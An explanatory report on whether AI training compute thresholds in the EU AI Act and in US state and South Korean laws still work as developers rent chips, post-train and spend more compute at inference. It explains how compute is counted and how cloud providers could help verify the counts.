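# Whether training compute thresholds still work when compute is rented and spent at inference

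## What a training compute threshold is and which laws use one

A training compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on the developer of an AI model once training the model uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. A developer whose model passes the threshold must, for example, notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or publish a safety plan.

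Training compute thresholds entered law in 2023 and 2024. At the time, most large AI models came from one enormous training run, which the developer planned well in advance and carried out on a supercomputer. Many developers now rent chips in cloud providers' data centres. Developers also keep training models after release, and they get better answers from finished models by letting them compute for longer. Whether a count of training operations still identifies the right models depends on what the count measures and why people expected it to track danger.

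### Operations, training and inference

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform each second, which chip makers advertise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's FLOP/s rating is the car's speed.

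Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that speed, 10,000 A100s would reach the EU's threshold in a little over five weeks and the 10^26 threshold in about a year. A real run takes longer because chips reach only part of their peak speed in practice. The length of the run makes no legal difference, since 10,000 chips running for a year perform the same total operations as 100,000 running for five weeks.

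An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular architecture. Training uses data to adjust the parameters so that the model's predictions improve. The first stage, pretraining, is usually by far the largest, and teaches the model to predict text or other data from a huge and varied collection. Post-training then adjusts the pretrained model further, and includes fine-tuning on smaller, more specific data sets and reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's attempts and makes the behavior that led to those rewards more likely.

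Post-training can improve models substantially with relatively little compute. For models released before mid-2024, Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 per cent, leaving aside one small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A developer can therefore make a large improvement this way while adding very little to the operations a threshold counts.

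Inference is the running of a trained model to produce output. The model's parameters stay fixed, and each request requires new computation, which is not counted in the training total. One request uses far less compute than a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that inference across all users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

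### Why compute came to stand in for capability

The link between compute and capability is empirical. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found regular curves, known as scaling laws, that relate training compute to a model's loss, meaning the amount of error in its predictions. Loss fell smoothly when developers raised compute together with the amount of data and the number of parameters. Models with lower loss tended to do better on practical tests, such as MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam. Developers acted on this pattern, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

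Practical abilities follow compute less neatly than loss does. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a measure that gave partial credit would show steady improvement. Heim and Koessler grant that this may be true, but all-or-nothing results are often the ones people care about, such as whether a sum is right or whether a self-driving car crashes. Regulators therefore can't tell from a FLOP total which abilities a model has. The total is only a sign that the model has gone further than the ones people already understand, which is a reason to examine it.

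Heim and Koessler reason that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is loose, and the last is probably the loosest, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether the technology helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack. They conclude that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

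The training compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP would need a sixteenth as much after three years, about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion, and recommend that regulators update the threshold, but they are less sure whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since a fixed threshold will cover more and more small developers. Evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless would be another reason to raise it.

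### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended training compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, when the United States had one in an executive order and the EU had just adopted its own. They consider training compute a poor measure of danger, but know of no other that a regulator could use as early and as cheaply to decide which general-purpose models deserve a closer look.

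Part of the argument for thresholds is that training compute is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data, or infer it from records of hardware use, and the resulting number does not go out of date the way a benchmark does. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for the calculation, but they think this matters little while training compute grows fourfold a year, because differences between methods are small compared with differences between generations of models. That holds for models as a whole, but for a developer at 9 × 10^25 operations, the choice of method determines whether the law applies.

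Companies also estimate training compute before a run starts, because the largest runs can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. This allows legal duties to begin during training, when a company may need to protect the partly trained parameters from theft. Companies can test capabilities only once a model exists and count users only after its release.

Outsiders could also check a developer's compute use. A cloud provider can see how much capacity a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. Heim and Koessler write that regulators could build on this through protocols that protect trade secrets, but they leave open whether anyone does such checks.

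Developers cannot easily avoid a threshold by using less compute, because with the same algorithms that would produce a weaker model. Thresholds also mostly exclude universities and start-ups, at least until prices fall, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, before salaries and experiments. They assume that Nvidia's H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic.

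Quantities that are easy to measure tend to be weaker guides to risk than those that are hard to measure. Heim and Koessler would therefore attach only light or reversible duties to the compute threshold, such as notification, testing and precautionary security, and base any more costly duties on the test results. Other fields of regulation already use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. Heim and Koessler also think many duties on AI developers, including those on copyright, privacy and discrimination in hiring, should not depend on compute at all.

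Treating the threshold as a filter largely answers the common complaint that it catches harmless models. The developer of such a model does some paperwork and testing, and can then show that the model is harmless. The answer is much weaker for a capable model that falls below the threshold, because no test follows and the mistake may never be discovered. Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Responding to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that training compute would become a worse guide if pretraining stopped being decisive. Much of the case for the filter depends on their forecast that any such change would be gradual, and that post-training was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute.

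### The rules as they stand in December 2026

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a "frontier model" in nearly identical words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template modelled on California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published on 22 October 2026, lists the same three states. South Korea's rule is in its AI Basic Act and a decree under it, which the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) summarises.

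| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Does inference count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 to 55, as quoted by Heim and Koessler | More than 10^25 FLOP | A rebuttable presumption of "systemic risk"; notice to the European Commission within two weeks; model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Not when users run the model. Generating synthetic training data before release does count | In force since August 2024 |
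| California SB 53 (AGORA) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | A transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million in revenue: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count | Enacted 29 September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act (New York State Senate) | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | As in California | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
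| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois General Assembly) | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | As in California | Signed 6 July 2026; disclosure from 2027, framework and audit from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32, and decree, Article 24, as summarised by Shin & Kim | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus cutting-edge technology and a likely broad impact on fundamental rights | Risk assessment and mitigation results go to the science minister; a risk management system | No. The line refers to cumulative compute in training | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines and most investigations |
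| US Executive Order 14110, as quoted by Heim and Koessler | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security of the parameters and safety-test results | No | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |

These laws use their thresholds differently. In the EU, a model above 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. This comes close to the filter Heim and Koessler describe. The three states' definitions provide no way to exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. In the findings of SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies,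 or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. South Korea's scope is narrower still, since a model must also meet the other two conditions.

The states require every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report and disclose serious incidents. They place heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first defined large developers by compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test.

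The state laws target rare but very large harms. They define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it tests for such abilities and what it does when it finds them. Of the three states, only Illinois also requires the developer to hire an outside auditor every year, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond the earlier laws. All three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*),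 which in effect means every major developer in the world.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, but lawmakers chose to count later training too. Heim and Koessler argued that scaling laws describe pretraining compute, so no research supports a cumulative figure; that fine-tuning adds little to the total; and that re-measuring every version would be a heavy burden because many companies fine-tune the same model many times. The EU counts all activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", and a recital of the Act names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The states count the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. If post-training compute grows to rival pretraining, Heim and Koessler's second reason will no longer hold, and counting pretraining alone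 would leave out a large part of the compute used to make the model.

The two wordings also differ on timing. The EU recital refers to work before deployment, while the states' definition has no such end point, so on its plain wording a model could cross 10^26 months after release because its developer kept improving it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have addressed part of this by treating a covered model as a new one once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no equivalent figure. It requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

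No rule in the table counts the inference compute used to answer users or to let a model work longer on a hard problem. The EU makes a partial exception for synthetic data, meaning training data that a model writes. Writing this data is technically inference, but it counts toward the total because its purpose is to improve the next model. The same computation can therefore count or not, depending on how its output is used.

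The laws contain few provisions for checking how much compute a developer has used. In the EU, the provider has to notify the Commission when its model crosses the threshold or is going to. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26. Every transparency report must include items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the training compute. Illinois requires an audit only of companies that already count as large frontier developers, so the audit does not check whether other developers have crossed the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether parties other than the developer can verify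 the result. Heim and Koessler claimed nearly the same practical advantages for compute in 2024.

The US federal government has moved away from a fixed compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the first measure anywhere to put one into effect, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. Crowell & Moring describe a more recent executive order that sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models, contains no compute figure and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

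### What a threshold takes for granted

All of these rules rely on three assumptions, which the statutes mostly leave unspoken.

A training compute threshold treats training as one bounded event, because a total needs a beginning and an end, and somebody has to decide which computing belongs to which model. Californian law applies to a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model or intends to use enough compute for one, which depends on the developer having a plan whose size can be foreseen. This approach fits poorly when a developer updates a model every few weeks or builds it partly from the output of an older model.

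Someone can verify the compute count. A regulator doesn't need to watch every chip, but it needs a way to find a developer that miscounted or chose a convenient counting method. Heim and Koessler suggested using compute providers for this. That works best when one provider hosts the entire run and can distinguish training from other uses of the same machines.

The training compute count predicts capability. A first filter can tolerate a good deal of error, but the count must still put the most capable models above the threshold most of the time. It must keep doing so as algorithms improve and as developers use a larger share of their compute for post-training and inference.

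## How the compute of a training run is counted

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two standard ways to estimate training compute, from hardware records or from the model's design and data, and let developers choose. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) would require developers to report both estimates. Its four authors wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and their views are not the Commission's position. One of them, Heim, also co-wrote the 2024 defence of thresholds.

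### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

The training compute of a run is C = N × L × H × U, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

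Nvidia's H100 chip peaks near 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). A developer with 20,000 chips would need about 146 days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 15 days on the same chips.

The method works for any training technique because it counts all the computing the chips did. For the same reason, it can't separate kinds of computing that ran on the same chips, which matters if a law counts only some kinds. It also misses work done on somebody else's machines, for example when a developer pays to use another company's model to write training data.

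The number of chips and the hours are easy to record, but utilisation is harder to determine. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Across that range, 50 million H100 GPU-hours could amount to anywhere from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the same run could fall below or above the American threshold.

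### Counting from the model and its data

The other method needs no hardware records. For a standard language model the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 comes from the two passes a model makes over each token in training. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations. A model with 2 × 10^11 parameters trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens therefore used about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the hardware method, the same run would take 20,000 H100s about 26 days at 40% utilisation.

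The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in a passage, and this computation grows with the passage's length. The error is usually small. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on passages of 131,000. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. A developer that trained mainly on very long passages would need the detailed calculation.

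A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so P should be the number of active parameters. Suppose the model in the example stored 1.2 × 10^12 parameters and used a sixth of them for each token. The active parameters give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as before, but counting all the parameters would give 1.08 × 10^26 and wrongly put the model over the American threshold. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters and offers the short formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, a developer has to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

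Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If a model writes ten attempts for every one it trains on, writing takes about 20 operations per parameter for each training token and training takes 6. A developer that counted only the training tokens would report less than a quarter of the total. The gap was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it.

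The two methods are also less independent than they look. Developers usually measure utilisation by dividing the tokens a cluster processed per second by the most it could have processed at peak speed. Calculating that maximum requires the number of operations per token, which normally comes from the 6 × P rule. Putting the resulting utilisation figure into the hardware formula gives 6 × P × D again, so the match doesn't confirm either answer. Chip-monitoring software reports a different "GPU utilisation", the share of time in which a chip was doing any work, which can be close to 100% even when the chip runs at less than half its peak speed. The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without saying which of these it means.

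### Arithmetic with fewer bits

Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, and developers increasingly train partly in 8-bit arithmetic. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The 70 million GPU-hours that yield 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would therefore yield about 2 × 10^26 in 8-bit, at the same utilisation. A developer using the hardware method must use the peak speed for the format it trained in, though runs often mix formats.

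Erben and colleagues also favour counting all operations equally. They argue that, at the same total FLOP, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic does only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. But they depart from this principle for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. They suggest lowering the 6 in the formula to about 0.16 for such models because BitNet's operations take about 38 times less energy. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then count as about 2.7 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold.

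The American state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", which would include most of BitNet's arithmetic. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, and the Commission has not explained how to treat a model trained largely with integer operations.

### What belongs in the total

For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the European Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission also treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but for that threshold it counts only the compute that directly updated the model's parameters.

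Erben and colleagues also include compute by default. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it directly updated the final model's parameters or produced training material that depended on the model's state at that moment. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself count because each game reflected what the program could do at the time and would have been much less useful for training another program.

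| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including samples the developer throws away | Does not count if other models could learn from the same data |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs train this one | Does not count | Does not count, but running the teacher during training does |
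| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's attempts | Does not count | Does not count, unless the two models train each other |
| Combining several trained models into one | Add the compute of all of them | Count a shared starting model once and add the rest; if finished models become the experts in a mixture, count only the largest |
| Failed experiments and abandoned runs | Does not count | Does not count |

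The most obvious disagreement is over whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues compare synthetic data to a data set written by people, which a developer can store and reuse for other models. They add that the compute is hard to trace, since one widely used collection, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A developer may also generate a hundred samples and keep one, so two identical samples can take very different amounts of compute. The Commission deals with this by counting the compute for every sample generated, including those the developer discards. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the Commission had little choice about including synthetic data, because a recital of the AI Act names it.

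The Commission exempts public data because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell from other public text. Read literally, though, the exemption would let a developer use a lot of compute to generate a data set, publish it and leave that compute out of its own total.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can leave even more compute uncounted. If a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and 8 × 10^24 on a student, including the compute for the teacher's outputs, the student stays below the EU's threshold of 10^25 even though much of its ability came from the larger run. Excluding the teacher's compute is easier to defend when the teacher has been released and is already subject to duties of its own than when the company keeps it to itself.

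The Commission's rule is stricter for combined models. If a developer builds a mixture of experts from ten finished models that took 10^25 FLOP each to train, the Commission would count 10^26 FLOP, while Erben and colleagues would count 10^25. They argue that combining models mostly brings together abilities the parts already had. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, but had seen no evidence of it happening.

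Both leave out failed and exploratory runs. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons its developers learned, such as research that led to a more efficient training method. This ties the count to one model, but it also lets a company use far more compute on experiments than on the final run without increasing the total.

Interruptions within a run are a smaller problem. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures about every three hours lowered utilisation by only about 1% in the training of Llama 3. But sometimes a developer discovers that a week of training went wrong and restarts from an earlier saved copy of the model. The hardware records include that week, even though the final model contains none of its updates. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues address this case directly.

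### How much error is acceptable

The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as their best judgement is that the true figure is within 30% of the one they report. Providers must document their assumptions and give the total to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25.

Near the threshold, a 30% error can change which side of it a model falls on. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 may have used 10^25, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have stayed below the threshold. The Commission has no rule for deciding these cases. It tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, and it considers the size of any excess when a provider argues that its model should be exempt from the stricter duties.

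The margin exists partly because the Commission expects an estimate before the main pretraining run begins, when the run's length and utilisation are still forecasts. Erben and colleagues think developers can be confident of the total only from about two weeks before training starts, once they have committed the chips and settled the configuration. The estimate is much rougher one to three months ahead, while they are still designing the model.

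Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some gaps were much larger. A developer with a typical model could get two estimates 1.4 times apart and report whichever it preferred, because a true figure midway between them would be within 30% of each.

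Erben and colleagues would remove that choice by taking the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). For an average model, this puts the official figure about 18% from each estimate. In the report's annex, however, they recommend the harmonic mean, which is always slightly lower when the estimates differ. With estimates of 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, so only the geometric mean would put the model over the EU's threshold.

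They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of smaller items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They chose 20% because it roughly matches the remaining measurement error, and because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart. This exemption is sensible for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But a developer that had used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could leave out 19% of it and report 9.7 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold.

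The 20% rule has another drawback, which Erben and colleagues acknowledge. They examined the training of Tülu 405B, an open model that the research institute AllenAI built on top of Llama. In one late step, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. This step used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some five orders of magnitude less than the original training, but the model's average test score still rose from 58.2 to 61.2. A regulator worried about a particular ability might care about such a step even though it adds very little to the total, so Erben and colleagues would let the regulator ask for it.

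### What the laws leave undefined

The definitions in California, New York and Illinois prescribe no counting method or margin of error, and they don't specify how to treat private synthetic data, teacher models or merged models. Two developers could make identical models, count the compute differently and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, without either being clearly wrong.

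The EU has provided more detail in guidelines, but these do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter in practice because the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The compute figures still come from the developers, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical check on them.

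### Where to set the threshold and when to move it

An accurate count is useful only if the threshold is in the right place. Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold should capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than track a fixed level of ability. They recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would have regulators designate unusually capable smaller models individually, since lowering the threshold to include them would also cover many older models.

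A threshold that follows the most advanced models has to keep rising. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a regulator that reviews the threshold every six months has to allow for about a doubling between reviews. Erben and colleagues considered tying the threshold automatically to the largest known run, for instance at a tenth of its compute. This would keep pace with the industry, but developers couldn't plan around a moving figure, and the leading companies could influence it through what they chose to disclose. Scheduled reviews are more predictable, though a breakthrough might come just after one. Erben and colleagues lean towards a standing body of experts that assesses the threshold continuously, and they also suggest two formal reviews a year.

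They thought no adjustment of the threshold would help if developers stopped training larger base models and relied instead on post-training that needed little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, but they reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. They admitted that they probably would not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

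Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold as technology changes (European Commission's *Article 51*), but the Act gives no formula or timetable. Bertuzzi (2025), of the news service MLex, wrote that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among those priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, although he expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

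## What changes when the computing power is rented

Training a model takes the same number of operations on rented chips as on owned ones, and the developer has the same legal duties. The EU's rules apply to the company that develops a model and puts it on the market (the AI Act calls this company the "provider", which doesn't mean a cloud provider). The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to whoever trained the model or began to train it. None of these laws requires a cloud provider to notice when a customer passes 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

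Renting changes who holds the evidence. A developer with its own data centre has the only full records of what its chips did, so a regulator depends on the company it is checking. When the developer rents, the cloud provider also keeps records, for billing. The provider usually has less reason to misstate them, unless it has invested in the developer. But its machines may be in a country where the regulator has no authority.

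A company that rents chips can also reach a threshold without first building a data centre. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation. That estimate is cautious, since the hardware formula gives about 57 days at the same utilisation and the H100's full 16-bit speed. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, and a company could reach it in about two months with 5,000 rented H100s at 40% utilisation. A regulator who looked only for owners of large data centres would miss that company.

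### What a cloud provider can see

Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with six commercial providers, large and small, and on providers' published privacy policies. They found that providers already collect most of the information needed for a rough compute count.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it shows | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Who is paying | A customer can falsify much of it |
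| Type and number of chips, and hours booked | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Very hard to falsify |
| Power use, and network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines are working together, and how hard | Hard to disguise without losing speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Hard to disguise without losing speed |
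| The customer's code, data and model settings | No | Which model the job belongs to | Providers normally can't look, by design |

A customer who books 20,000 H100s for 100 days is billed for 48 million GPU-hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could perform at most 1.7 × 10^26 operations, and at the usual 20% to 60% utilisation they would perform between 3.4 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26. The provider can tell from the bill alone that this customer had enough compute to pass the EU's threshold several times over, and might just have reached the American one.

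Heim and colleagues call this figure the theoretical compute budget. A provider can improve on it by measuring utilisation instead of assuming it. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, and the flow of data between a chip and its memory gives another estimate. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations.

Even a well-measured compute budget is only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model. A provider's records are therefore more useful for ruling out a training run above a threshold than for proving one. If the customer's whole budget was below 10^25 operations, no training run on those machines can have passed the EU's threshold. If the budget was 10^26, the customer may have trained one very large model, trained twenty smaller ones or spent the whole period answering users' requests.

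To tell these cases apart, the provider has to work out what the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues expected a large pretraining run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips under a steady load, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A model serving the public constantly exchanges data with the outside world. Researchers have trained classifiers on such signals, and one group, using more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT, reached 95% accuracy in telling ten model architectures apart.

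Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would hold in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm could bring in a regulator. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who try to mislead them.

Changes in training methods make it harder for a provider to tell training from inference. While a model generates attempts during reinforcement learning, the provider would see much the same activity inside the machines as when a model serves users. A classifier designed around the pretraining runs of 2024 could therefore label a lot of training as inference, which the thresholds mostly leave out.

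The provider also can't tell which model a job belongs to, or what data went into it, without the customer's help. Some chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. In principle, a customer could use it to prove a single fact, such as how much compute a run used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that few people had worked on this for training runs.

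Meters built into the chip would give a more direct count. The H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Billing records, which Ansari rates as usable now, will probably remain the main outside evidence for some time.

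Each provider sees only its own machines, so work spread over several providers is harder to add up.

### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Banks must check who their customers are, keep records and act on suspicious transfers. Large cloud providers would be easier to supervise than banks because there are far fewer of them, and few of their customers rent enough chips to matter. The paper gives providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

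As a securer, a provider protects the models on its machines from theft, with guards and locks as well as network defences. Security doesn't help anyone count operations, but several laws require it above a threshold, and a developer that rents its computing power can't provide it alone. Heim and colleagues judged that, if customers also did their part, existing protection would stop most opportunistic attackers but would almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers.

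A record keeper stores information, most of which it already collects, and hands it over when the law requires. The records would help investigators trace a model to its developer after an accident. A government could also see from the aggregated records how much compute different parts of the economy use.

A verifier has to do more when the computing power is rented. In the procedure Heim and colleagues describe, the provider first lists the hardware it rents out that could train a frontier model, then runs known jobs on it to learn what they look like from outside. Customers must prove their identity and declare what they plan to do before renting this hardware. The provider compares each declaration with its measurements and investigates where they disagree. For example, a customer might declare that it is training several small models, each under a threshold, rather than one large model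 above it.

Providers can enforce a rule by refusing service, and they already have the technical means to cut off any customer. A law could forbid them from supplying a very large cluster until the customer shows that it has notified the government. Providers can't currently block one particular model without blocking the whole account unless they look at the customer's code.

Making compute providers enforcers would change how thresholds work more than giving them any of the other roles. A developer that fails to notify a regulator now risks a fine afterwards, whereas a provider with a duty to refuse the run could stop it before it began. But this would also let a private company halt a competitor's or a customer's most expensive project on the basis of an uncertain classification. Heim and colleagues accept that the government would need new legal authority, including formal rules on who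 may have access to compute and a way to appeal.

### Executive Order 14110 and its cloud rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave cloud providers a small part of this job. One provision required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of certain clusters of linked machines that they owned or were developing. It applied to clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Connection speed mattered because chips training one large model have to exchange results constantly, so a building full of poorly connected chips is much less useful for training.

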